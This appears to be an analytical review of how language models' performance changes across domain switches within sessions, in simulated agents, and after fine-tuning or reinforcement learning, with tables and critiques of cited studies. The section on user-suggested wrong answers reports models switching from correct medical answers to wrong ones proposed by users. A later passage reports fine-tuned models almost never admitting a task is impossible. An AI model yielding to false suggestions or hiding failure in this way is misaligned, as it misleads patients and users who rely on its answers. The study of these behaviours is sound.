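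A change in behaviour can easily be mistaken for lost ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported a large drop at identifying prime numbers, but all 500 of their test numbers were prime. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Always answering "prime" scores 100% on a test with only primes and always answering "not prime" scores 0%, but both score 50% on an even mixture. GPT-4's default guess had changed, but neither version could do the task.

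The same study reported lower scores for code generation because the June version of GPT-4 added ordinary text around its code, and the combined output no longer ran as a program. The test did not check whether the code itself was correct. The added text was a real problem for customers whose software it broke, but the lower scores were not evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

The reply goes further and argues that abilities should stay largely the same between updates, because models acquire them in initial training and later training mostly affects behaviour. This is less convincing now that developers also use later training to improve reasoning. A tester therefore can't assume that an update left abilities unchanged, and has to check with a test whose score doesn't depend much on format or default answers.

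### Should generality include stability?

Reynolds argues that general intelligence is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under stress, so stability is "constitutive of cluster membership". If a model scored 70% on reasoning but only 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later, Reynolds's example goes, it would be misleading to call it a 70% reasoner.

It is reasonable to expect a general system to keep its abilities when the subject changes, because people want to give it whatever comes up next. The 24-hour example is slightly odd, though, because waiting doesn't change a language model's weights. If the score fell by 40 points overnight, the likely explanations are that the first score depended on something in the session or that the provider changed the model. Stability over time and stability across subjects can therefore need separate tests.

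The main argument against Reynolds's view is that people also get worse when they switch tasks. In 1927, the psychologist Jersild had people add 6 to every number in a list, subtract 3 from every number, or alternate between the two. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, review the experiments that followed. People take longer over a list of alternating tasks than over a list with one task, a difference psychologists call a mixing cost. Within a mixed list, they are also slower and make more errors just after a change than when they repeat a task. This switch cost appears even when people know the change is coming or choose it themselves.

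Switching tasks can slow people down considerably, but it reduces their accuracy less. D'Souza's *Task Switching Over the Lifespan* tested more than 25,000 people online and found that a switch added 576 milliseconds, or 108%, to the time a task took. In two samples in *Task-switching Cost and Intrinsic Functional Connectivity in the Human Brain*, people got 97% right when repeating a task and 94% or 95% when switching. *On the relevance of the alpha frequency oscillation's small-world network architecture* reports 94.1% for repeating and 91.6% for switching.

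Practice reduces the switch cost but doesn't remove it. In *Age Differences in the Transfer and Maintenance of Practice-Induced Improvements*, one group of younger adults cut their switch cost from 129 to 38 milliseconds over four training sessions. According to *Cross-Modal Transfer Following Auditory Task-Switching Training in Old Adults*, training can eliminate the mixing cost, but some switch cost remains even after hundreds of thousands of trials. If generality required a transition effect of zero, humans, the standard AGI has to match, would probably fail.

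These figures are no excuse for a drop like Birch's. Human accuracy falls by two or three points, not 25, and when the switches are predictable, usually only the first trial after a switch is slower. But the experiments use tasks that take about a second, such as deciding whether a digit is odd. They don't measure how well a lawyer drafts a contract after a morning of mathematics, so they don't provide a human baseline for that kind of change either.

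The baselines also have to match. A switch cost compares a new task with a repeated one in the same mixed list, while a transition effect compares work late in a session with a fresh start. If Birch also dropped to 60 after several hours of law, session length would explain the drop better than the change of subject. The closer counterpart to a human switch cost is $s(b \mid a) - s(b \mid b)$, the law score after mathematics minus the law score after an equal amount of law.

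*Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control* describes two explanations, which may both be true, for why people do worse just after switching tasks. People need time to prepare for the new task, and the old task carries over and interferes. Carry-over could also affect a language model, because its input can still contain all of the earlier mathematics when the law questions arrive.

The distinction matters in practice because a harness could fix Birch's drift by opening a fresh session for every task, without teaching it any law, but Alder would still fail. Calling both systems "not general" would hide this difference. The fix has limits, because a contract that depends on the morning's calculations needs those results in the new session, and carrying them over could bring back some of the interference.

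Anyone who includes stability in the definition also has to choose how to measure it. One of Reynolds's indices is the correlation between a system's capability profile before and after a disturbance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The index depends on the shape of the profile, not its overall level. If Reynolds's example system lost 30 points in each of its ten domains, its average would fall from 69.5 to 39.5, but the index would be 1.

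The term "generality" is clearer if it refers only to breadth in a stated condition, with stability as a separate requirement. Under this definition, Birch is general enough to include law in fresh sessions, but it is unstable after mathematics. A company that claims only the fresh-session result doesn't need to show stability. A company that claims its system can replace an employee whose work changes through the day needs to show both, and the allowed drop in performance should be based on how people perform on the same sequence of work.

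## What happens when the domain changes during a session?

Researchers have run small versions of the test that Birch failed, usually with a few exchanges of conversation instead of hours of mathematics. They found some losses in performance, but the cause is hard to tell because other things change along with the subject. When a user turns from mathematics to law, the model's input is longer and much of it is no longer relevant. The user may also have spent the session questioning the model's answers.

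Each cause needs a different fix. For example, a harness could remove old, irrelevant text, but that wouldn't help a model that accepts wrong answers suggested by the user. That could happen even in a session that stays on legal questions.

### Six summaries, then an algebra question

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) filled a conversation with examples of one task and then asked a question from another. A model might see six news articles with their summaries, followed by a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. The researchers put correct answers in the history, rather than the model's own, so earlier mistakes couldn't explain later ones. They then compared the model's accuracy after this history with its accuracy on the same questions in a fresh session.

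They tested four models, all now old. The table shows how six turns of each task changed accuracy in algebra. The changes are relative, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

| Model | Fresh accuracy | After summaries | After film reviews | After questions about tweets | After more algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | −22.6% ± 7.3 | +12.2% ± 5.6 | −8.5% ± 6.0 | +32.9% ± 12.1 |
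| Llama-7B | 28.3% | −19.3% ± 1.2 | −13.1% ± 4.6 | −12.3% ± 4.4 | −1.4% ± 14.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | −10.4% ± 11.3 | +1.8% ± 3.8 | −14.1% ± 11.9 | +16.2% ± 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | −7.6% ± 4.5 | −9.2% ± 3.1 | −7.6% ± 2.7 | +0.3% ± 3.1 |

The seemingly large losses after summaries amount to only roughly three to five fewer correct answers per model on a test of 99 questions. The ± figures, which presumably show the spread over repeated runs, are sometimes larger than the changes. Another table in the paper, apparently from a single run, shows no change for GPT-4 after summaries.

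Three of the models also did little or no better than guessing on the algebra questions, even before any switch. Guessing among four options gets 25% right, and Mistral scored 21%. Its relative fall of 22.6% is the largest in the table, but the model had little skill to lose. GPT-4's fall of 4.4 percentage points is the most meaningful because only GPT-4 clearly beat guessing. Even so, a different set of 99 questions could easily have moved its score by that much.

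Film reviews were a better test. The models judged whether about 1,070 reviews were positive or negative, and scored between 87% and 92% when they started fresh. Of the 12 switches into this task from another, 11 changed accuracy by less than 3%. The exception was Llama's switch from algebra, which lowered its accuracy by 5.3%, or nearly five percentage points.

Some domain switches improved performance. Mistral did better at algebra after film reviews, and GPT-4's summaries scored 12.5% higher on a measure of overlap with reference summaries when they followed algebra.

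### A measure that needs no answer key

A company can't easily calculate such losses on its customers' conversations, because nobody has marked the answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of sensitivity, $\tau$ (tau), that uses only the model's own probabilities:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^{*} \mid u)}{P(r^{*} \mid u, h)}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the new question, $h$ is the history, and $r^{*}$ is the answer the model gives in a fresh session. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions and histories. Suppose the fresh answer has probability 0.6 without the history and 0.3 with it. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A tau of zero means the history made no difference on average to the fresh answer's probability, and a negative tau means it made that answer more likely.

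Tau measures change, which isn't always harmful. If the fresh answer was wrong, a history that makes it less likely may improve the result. Tau also depends on wording, because $r^{*}$ is the whole text of the answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and the history makes each of them 15% less likely, tau is about 3.3, even if the model still reaches the same conclusion.

Llama's results show how much tau and accuracy can diverge. Its largest tau in algebra was 31.5, after a history of more algebra, when the task hadn't changed and accuracy fell by only 1.4%. After a history of summaries, accuracy fell by 19.3%, but tau was just 5.2. Tau may be useful for detecting that the history is affecting answers, but someone would still have to check whether the answers got worse. Calculating tau also requires access to the model's probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues didn't have for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

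### Was the change of task to blame?

To test whether any unrelated history would cause the same loss, Gupta and colleagues gave the two small models random conversations that the models had generated. Accuracy on film reviews didn't change, but accuracy in algebra did, especially for Llama. The researchers conclude that the change of task causes most of the loss. The film review results fit this explanation, but the algebra result is evidence against it, since Llama did worse after conversations that belonged to no particular task.

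Comparing algebra after summaries with algebra after more algebra is closer to how psychologists measure switch costs. The losses look bigger by this comparison, especially for Mistral, which fell by 22.6% after summaries and gained 32.9% after more algebra. But the history contained correct answers, so the six solved algebra problems also served as examples. The gap therefore combines harm from the summaries with help from the examples.

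Longer messages in the history didn't seem to be the cause. In algebra, both small models did worst after summarization, the task with the shortest messages. This pattern didn't hold when the question was about a film review.

The similarity between tasks didn't explain much either. Gupta and colleagues asked four chatbots to rank the tasks by similarity, and all four put film reviews furthest from algebra. Yet Mistral improved at algebra after film reviews and got worse after summaries. The same switch also affected models differently, so there may be no list of risky switches that applies to all of them.

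Part of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than reduced ability. The models had to put their answers between tags, and some broke this format more often after a switch. GPT-3.5 and Mistral tended to do this on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 and Llama on film reviews.

### Noticing that the topic has changed

Earlier work in a session is more likely to interfere if the model treats it as relevant to the new question. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could tell when earlier messages stopped being relevant. The researchers joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so they knew where the topic changed. At each user message, the model had to say whether the user was continuing or changing the subject, and list the earlier messages that still mattered, which should be none after a change of subject.

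The table shows results for six of the models. Detection is an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the model catches every change and raises no false alarms. The carry-over rate is the share of real changes at which the model still listed old messages as relevant.

| Model | Detection, factual questions | Carry-over, factual questions | Detection, personal chat | Carry-over, personal chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
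| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88% | 0.55 | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.4% | 0.71 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 11% |
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 31% |

On factual questions, the best models had almost no trouble. In personal chat, o3 kept old messages at nearly a third of the domain changes, perhaps because one piece of small talk can look like a continuation of another. GPT-4o mini was the best of the ten models at detecting changes in chat, but it listed old messages as relevant every time.

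A phrase announcing the new topic raised o3's detection score in chat from 0.76 to 0.86 and cut its carry-over rate from 31% to 18%. Changes that came later in a conversation were harder to detect, particularly for models that don't reason before answering. This may be because later changes have more text before them.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model ignore earlier material. It may help, but it isn't necessary, because GPT-4o doesn't reason in this way and still had a lower carry-over rate in chat than o3.

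The experiment contains a real change of topic, but it doesn't measure whether the answers got worse afterward. A model could list an old message as relevant and still answer correctly, or leave a message off the list and still be influenced by it.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test tests something similar over many turns. A player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule is correct, and learns only whether each match was right. In the version from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row. The player's score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses needed to get five in a row.

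The ten models tested in the paper, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did better on this test than on the other two, which cover visual patterns and spatial memory. Several reached the range of the 11 human participants, who averaged 0.84 when they, like the models, could see their earlier moves. Weaker models struggled when the cards were images. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they either abandoned it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out.

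This game changes the rule but not the domain, so going back to a discarded rule only resembles the interference that might follow a change of domain. Across the ten models, scores on the harder text version correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores on a rerun of the Gupta experiment. Ten models are too few to rule out a stronger link, but card sorting is poor evidence for how a model would handle a move from algebra to law.

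### Longer input and irrelevant text

Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of irrelevant text. The test used 200 questions that require combining two or more facts from documents such as company filings and Wikipedia articles. Each question came in a single prompt, with no conversation before it. Here are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only one of the five models with clean results:

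| Content of the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the relevant passages | 85% |
| Relevant passages plus neutral filler | 82% |
| Irrelevant passages mixed in, 20% load | 82% |
| Irrelevant passages mixed in, 50% load | 78% |
| Irrelevant passages mixed in, 80% load | 72% |
| All irrelevant passages placed first | 78% |

The loss from neutral filler was small enough to be noise, so Adapala concludes that irrelevant content harms performance and length alone doesn't. But the filler was also irrelevant, since it consisted of sentences from literature unrelated to the question. The comparison is probably between text that a model can easily ignore, such as a passage from a novel, and text that looks like the documents needed to answer the question.

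Putting all the irrelevant passages first is the condition most like a change of domain, because the old material ends before the new task starts. Accuracy fell by seven points in this condition, but the fall wasn't statistically significant. It tended to be larger when the irrelevant material called for a procedure similar to that of the real task, with a correlation of 0.42. If that holds up, moving between two similar contracts could cause more interference than moving from algebra to contracts. It would also help explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the distance between tasks predicted so little.

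The other four models provide little evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65% to 55% at the highest load, but the trend wasn't significant and some of its responses ended before the final answer. Two Llama models and a Mistral model scored 0% in every condition, including the one with only relevant passages. Adapala says the questions were too hard for them. But one of these models has 70 billion parameters and failed all 200 questions, so a problem with the answer format or the marking seems at least as likely.

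There is also evidence that many turns need not hurt performance much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a reading test that asks a question and then delivers the supporting passages one word per turn. The researchers fixed the model's reply to every word as "Okay". GPT-5 scored 0.936 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.930, but Grok 4 Fast scored only 0.461. The paper gives no scores for the same questions in a single message, but the maximum score is 1, so the extra turns can't have lowered GPT-5's score by more than 0.064.

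The paper's spatial memory test gives a similar result for longer tasks. A player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for searching where no token can be. On the hard text version, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got perfect scores, with about 60 guesses per game. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it had to read the boxes from images alone and 0.99 when text was added, so its problem was reading the images rather than keeping track of a long game.

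### When the user suggests wrong answers

In long conversations, users often propose answers of their own. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. As a baseline, each model was given all the answer options at once. In the conversation, it first chose between the correct answer and a wrong one. The researchers then offered the remaining wrong answers one at a time, each time asking the model to keep its current answer or switch. A wrong choice at any point counted as failure.

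| Model | US medical exam questions | Clinical cases | Indian medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% → 89.8% | 78.5% → 76.2% | 84.0% → 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% → 80.0% | 69.2% → 52.5% | 81.0% → 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% → 56.3% | 67.2% → 37.8% | 73.8% → 56.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% → 5.9% | 60.7% → 12.8% | 70.3% → 13.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% → 41.0% | 52.5% → 38.9% | 59.3% → 42.0% |

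GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points. Each of its scores comes from 400 questions, so these losses could be noise. A few very small models did better in the conversation than when given all the options at once.

Three Qwen 3 models make the average losses larger than the typical loss. They scored about 13% in the conversation on the Indian exam questions, which have four options. Flipping a coin at each of the three steps would give 12.5%. In a separate test, these models also switched to right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so they seem to have been choosing at random. Without them, the average loss on the US exam questions falls from 16.4 points to about 7.6.

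The format also gives a model more chances to fail. If a model makes the right choice 93% of the time at each of three independent steps, it gets through all three only 80% of the time. Its final score can therefore drop even if the conversation hasn't made it worse at any single decision. A control with the same number of neutral turns would have helped separate these effects.

GPT-5.2 was less reliable when every option was wrong and the correct answer was "none of the above". It kept that answer to the end on 69.5% of the US exam questions, but on only about 49% of the other two sets. Guo and colleagues report this as a loss of 21 to 35 points, but their baseline column repeats the models' accuracy on the ordinary questions, so the comparison isn't fair. The final figures are still a concern, because a patient with several wrong theories could persuade the model to accept one of them about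 half the time on questions like those in the two harder sets.

Every one of these conversations stays within a single medical question, so the domain never changes. A tester measuring the effect of switching from mathematics to law would have to keep the user from hinting at answers in either part.

Users can also lower a model's performance without suggesting anything false. Adapala recounts that Laban and colleagues simulated 200,000 conversations and found that performance fell by 39% when models moved from single-turn to multi-turn settings. One reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that models given incomplete information make assumptions too early, and the errors build up. This could happen in any domain, so a test of domain transitions would need to hold this effect constant too.

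### Drift in simulated agents

*Agent Drift* attempts to cover much longer periods, in which teams of AI agents work together for months. In Rath's simulation, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success dropped by 42%.

Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents modelled on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first 20 interactions of each workflow were its baseline. By 500 interactions, 53.2% of the financial systems had drifted, compared with 31.8% of the automation systems. According to the methods section, the observation windows of up to 18 months were also simulated. The limitations section could be misread as describing deployed systems, because it mentions these windows and data from "enterprise applications in financial services".

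The time of onset also depends on the threshold for drift, which Rath sets at a stability index of 0.85 in one part of the paper, 0.75 in another and 0.70 in a third. In the simulation, the index initially falls by 0.08 every 50 interactions. At that rate, an index starting at 0.94, the level of the untreated systems in one of Rath's experiments, would reach 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119. Using 0.75 instead of 0.85 as the threshold would roughly double the time to onset without any change in the agents.

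The reported harm is partly built into the comparison. Rath found that drifted systems needed human help 0.98 times per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones. But the index used to class systems as drifted or stable includes how often humans step in, so a system that needs more help, whatever the reason, is more likely to be classed as drifted.

The simulation suggests causes of drift that researchers could test on real agents. Old, irrelevant material may accumulate in the input, and agents may copy their own earlier habits, so that one wordy answer leads to more. Showing agents examples of their early work reduced drift by 70% in the simulation. However, the simulated agents keep their assigned roles throughout, so even a perfect simulation of this kind wouldn't show what happens when the domain changes.

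### Results on newer models

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra. The newest models Sinha and colleagues used came out in 2025, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model for which Adapala has a clean result. GPT-5.2, which Guo and colleagues tested in January 2026, is the closest to the current frontier, and its accuracy hardly fell.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reran two of the switches from Gupta's experiment on ten newer models, with 200 questions each. One went from film reviews to algebra, and the other from questions about tweets to film reviews. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.2% after the switch, GPT-5 95.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 94.8%. The weakest model, GLM-4.5V, scored 63.5%.

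The paper doesn't report scores from fresh sessions for these questions, so the transition effect can't be calculated from it. GPT-5 scored 95.8% after the switches, and its fresh score can't have exceeded 100%, so it lost at most 4.2 points. If the 95.8% is a simple average of the two switches, GPT-5 lost at most 8.4 points on either one. It would then have scored at least 91.6% in algebra after the film reviews, far above GPT-4's 58.6% in a fresh session. GLM-4.5V could have lost up to 36.5 points, so its score doesn't show whether the switch hurt its performance.

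These limits apply to easy questions after short histories. They don't rule out a much larger loss on harder work, such as drafting a contract after an afternoon of mathematics.

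## What happens when a system is trained for a new domain or updated?

Training changes the model itself, so if training in law makes it worse at algebra, the loss lasts until someone repairs the model or goes back to an older copy. A fresh session can undo the effects of work done in an earlier session because that work didn't change the model.

### Why training can erase an ability

A neural network keeps what it has learned in one shared set of weights. When a developer trains it on contracts, each step adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on contracts. If the training data contain no algebra, nothing stops these steps from changing weights the network needs for algebra, so its performance on algebra can get worse. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

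Whether a step does damage depends on the gradients of the two errors. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise an error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. For a small law-training step of size $\eta$,

$$\text{change in algebra error} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{law}},\, g_{\text{algebra}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. If it is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and the law training also improves algebra, but if it is negative, they point in broadly opposite directions and the law training makes algebra worse.

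Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, built on this idea a training method that stores a few old examples and corrects any step that would raise the error on them. They tested it on handwritten digits rotated to 20 different angles. An ordinary network trained on all the angles mixed together, in five passes, reached 89% accuracy, but only 43% when trained on one angle at a time. With the correction, training on one angle at a time also gave 89%.

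### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also proposed the standard table for measuring such losses. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the score on domain $j$ after training on domain $i$. Here is an invented example of a model that trains on algebra, then law, then medicine:

| | Algebra | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After algebra | **90** | 45 | 40 | 58 |
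| After law | 80 | **90** | 50 | 73 |
| After medicine | 65 | 80 | **95** | 80 |

The bold scores come straight after training in that domain. To find out what later training did to a domain, subtract its bold score from its score in the last row. Algebra has lost 25 points and law 10. Backward transfer is the average of these changes over every domain except the last, which has had no later training. With $T$ domains,

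$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right) = \frac{-25 - 10}{2} = -17.5$$

Forward transfer is the effect on domains whose turn hasn't come yet. Compare each domain's score just before its own training with its starting score $b_i$:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right) = \frac{5 + 10}{2} = 7.5$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took the baseline $b_i$ from a network with random weights. A language model already has abilities before anyone specialises it, so its score at that point is a better baseline.

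The average in the example rises at every stage and ends at 80. A company that published only the averages would report steady progress, even though the model would now fail algebra if the pass mark were 70.

Backward transfer can mislead in the same way because it is also an average. A loss of 25 points in algebra and a gain of 25 in law would average to zero. Backward transfer also covers only the domains in the training sequence. If this model could answer history questions before the training and no longer can, the loss doesn't appear in the table. That is a serious gap for a general model, which gets most of its domains from its initial training and may have hundreds that nobody thinks to retest.

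### How much do language models forget?

The measured losses range from nothing to several points. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Medical training lowered the average on three general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3, and training to use software tools lowered it from 81.1 to 74.8. The paper proposes a remedy for forgetting, which is a reason to choose settings where ordinary fine-tuning causes it.

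*CRMA* (2026), which also promotes its own method, trained a model in three phases with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. Backward transfer was −0.090 on exact-match accuracy, a drop of nine percentage points, and +0.182 on prediction error. Both figures show forgetting, because a higher error is worse. Anyone who compares backward transfer between papers has to check whether a positive value means improvement or forgetting.

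Losses also appear in much larger models. *CapTrack* (2026) trained Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters for law and medicine. Forgetting occurred even where the training largely succeeded, so the paper treats it as a regular side effect of effective training. However, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no catastrophic forgetting in clinical models tested on German benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense, and several models improved slightly.

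Training a model in one domain can improve its performance in another domain before it has trained on that one, an effect called forward transfer. In *TFGN* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained on prose, then Python code, then mathematics. Its perplexity on mathematical text had fallen by 2.4% before the mathematics phase, which the paper attributes to the Python training. This small improvement in predicting mathematical text may not mean that the model solves more problems.

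*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Cultural knowledge suffered more than most other categories. Models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot, while models trained on a broader mix of data did better.

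Comparing individual questions before and after training can reveal losses that average scores hide. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Those gains don't help a user who needs one of the lost answers.

Lucky guesses can look like forgetting, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an allowance for them. If a question has $k$ options, and $a$ is accuracy before training and $a'$ accuracy afterwards, the allowance is

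$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

The first factor estimates the share of questions the model initially got right by luck, and the second is the share it later gets wrong.

The allowance is too small under the paper's own assumption that a model either answers a question reliably or picks an option at random. Suppose a model that scores 80% on four-option questions is tested twice with no training in between. It reliably answers about 73% of the questions and picks at random on the other 27%. On the second run, 5% of all questions will go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 3.7% of the questions. The error arises because a question answered at random the first time is especially likely to be answered at random again. Some of the "low" forgetting may therefore be noise, and testing each original model twice would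 show how much.

### Lost, or only hard to reach?

A model can fail a question after training even though it still knows the answer. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models answered general questions with Python code that had the answer somewhere inside it, while others gave a number when the test asked for a letter. The scoring software often couldn't extract these answers. Showing a model a few examples of the right format reduced the problem, which suggests that training hadn't erased the facts.

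*HyperRepair* (2026) also cites studies suggesting that some declines come from how a model accesses its knowledge. Its method adds a separate repair pathway without changing the fine-tuned weights, and the paper reports that this can recover general abilities while keeping the new ones. If a small addition can restore an ability, much of what the ability needs was probably still in the model. This inference is weaker if the repair itself teaches the missing skill.

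The remedy depends on whether the knowledge is lost or only hard to reach, since a better prompt can fix a format problem but can't restore a fact the model no longer holds.

Developers can also prevent some of the loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay, which mixes old training data with the new, greatly reduces forgetting. If the old data is unavailable, a language model can generate text that resembles it. Smaller training steps can also help, but the model then needs many more of them.

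### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained dozens of copies on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested abilities the model already had, such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

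Reinforcement learning raised the score on the new task while scores on older tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning led to similar scores on the new task, but the model lost a substantial part of its older abilities, especially after training in mathematics.

Their explanation is that there are many ways to get a task right, and some require a bigger change than others. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$:

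$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C:

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| New model 1 | 74% | 24% | 2% | 0.30 |
| New model 2 | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.19 |

Both new models are right 98% of the time, but the second has changed far more. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the first kind because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can produce the second kind if whoever wrote the examples happened to prefer B.

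The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. When supervised fine-tuning used the correct labels closest to the old image model's behaviour, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far training moves a model from its old answers, regardless of the method.

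A later study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), supports the comparison. It trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and found that supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. However, the change in outputs did not fully predict the forgetting, which complicates the explanation.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training in mathematics improved some other tasks and caused forgetting on others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) explains one way this could happen. If an early stage of training rewards detailed steps and a later one rewards short answers, the rewards conflict, particularly when the questions look alike. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both methods, but they compared finished models that also differed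 in their data and starting points. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods more fairly, but on one small model.

### From maps to medical registration

Training can also teach a model a skill that works only in the domain where the model learned it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 software tools. One tool found a place's name from its telephone number, and another found its coordinates from its name. They then moved the trained models to medical registration, which changed the requests, the tools and the tools' replies at once.

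| Model | Places | Medical registration | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.3% | 26.8% | −2.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.3% | 59.2% | −23.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 87.8% | −3.5 |

Lv and colleagues emphasise the share of accuracy that each model kept, which was 96% after reinforcement learning and 72% after supervised fine-tuning. The original model kept 91%, but the fine-tuned model completes more than twice as many medical tasks, so its training transferred, but incompletely.

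The new domain also closely resembled the old one. Each medical tool had exactly one counterpart among the old tools. For example, the tool that found a place from its telephone number became one that found a medical facility from its hotline. The steps for solving a task stayed the same, and the model needed no medical knowledge.

Another test in the same study kept the subject of places but reversed the order in which some tools depended on one another. Accuracy fell to 43.6% with reinforcement learning and 39.7% with supervised fine-tuning. Changing the procedure therefore lowered accuracy much more than changing the subject did. A tester who changes only the vocabulary could easily overestimate how well a system transfers.

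The training also made the model less likely to report that a task was impossible. In some tasks, a necessary tool failed and no other tool could replace it, so this was the right response. The original model gave it 12.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.2%. Adding examples of failure to the training data raised the figure to 99.6%, which isn't surprising, since some of the examples taught this response. A test with only solvable tasks would have missed the drop to 0.2%.

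### Teams of agents in an untrained domain

A developer can specialise a system without touching the model's weights. In an adaptive multi-agent system, several copies of a model take different roles and pass messages to one another, and an algorithm uses training examples to choose the roles and connections. So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, optimised such systems for one domain at a time and tested each in six. These are the percentages for AgentDropout, a method that starts with every agent connected and removes links, using the model GPT-oss-20B:

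| Optimised for | Law | Detective puzzles | Multi-document questions | Science | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | **63.5** | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective puzzles | 53.4 | **47.9** | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Multi-document questions | 63.2 | 49.0 | **58.4** | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | **38.9** | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | **63.8** | 75.1 |
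| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | **72.5** |
| All six | 60.2 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

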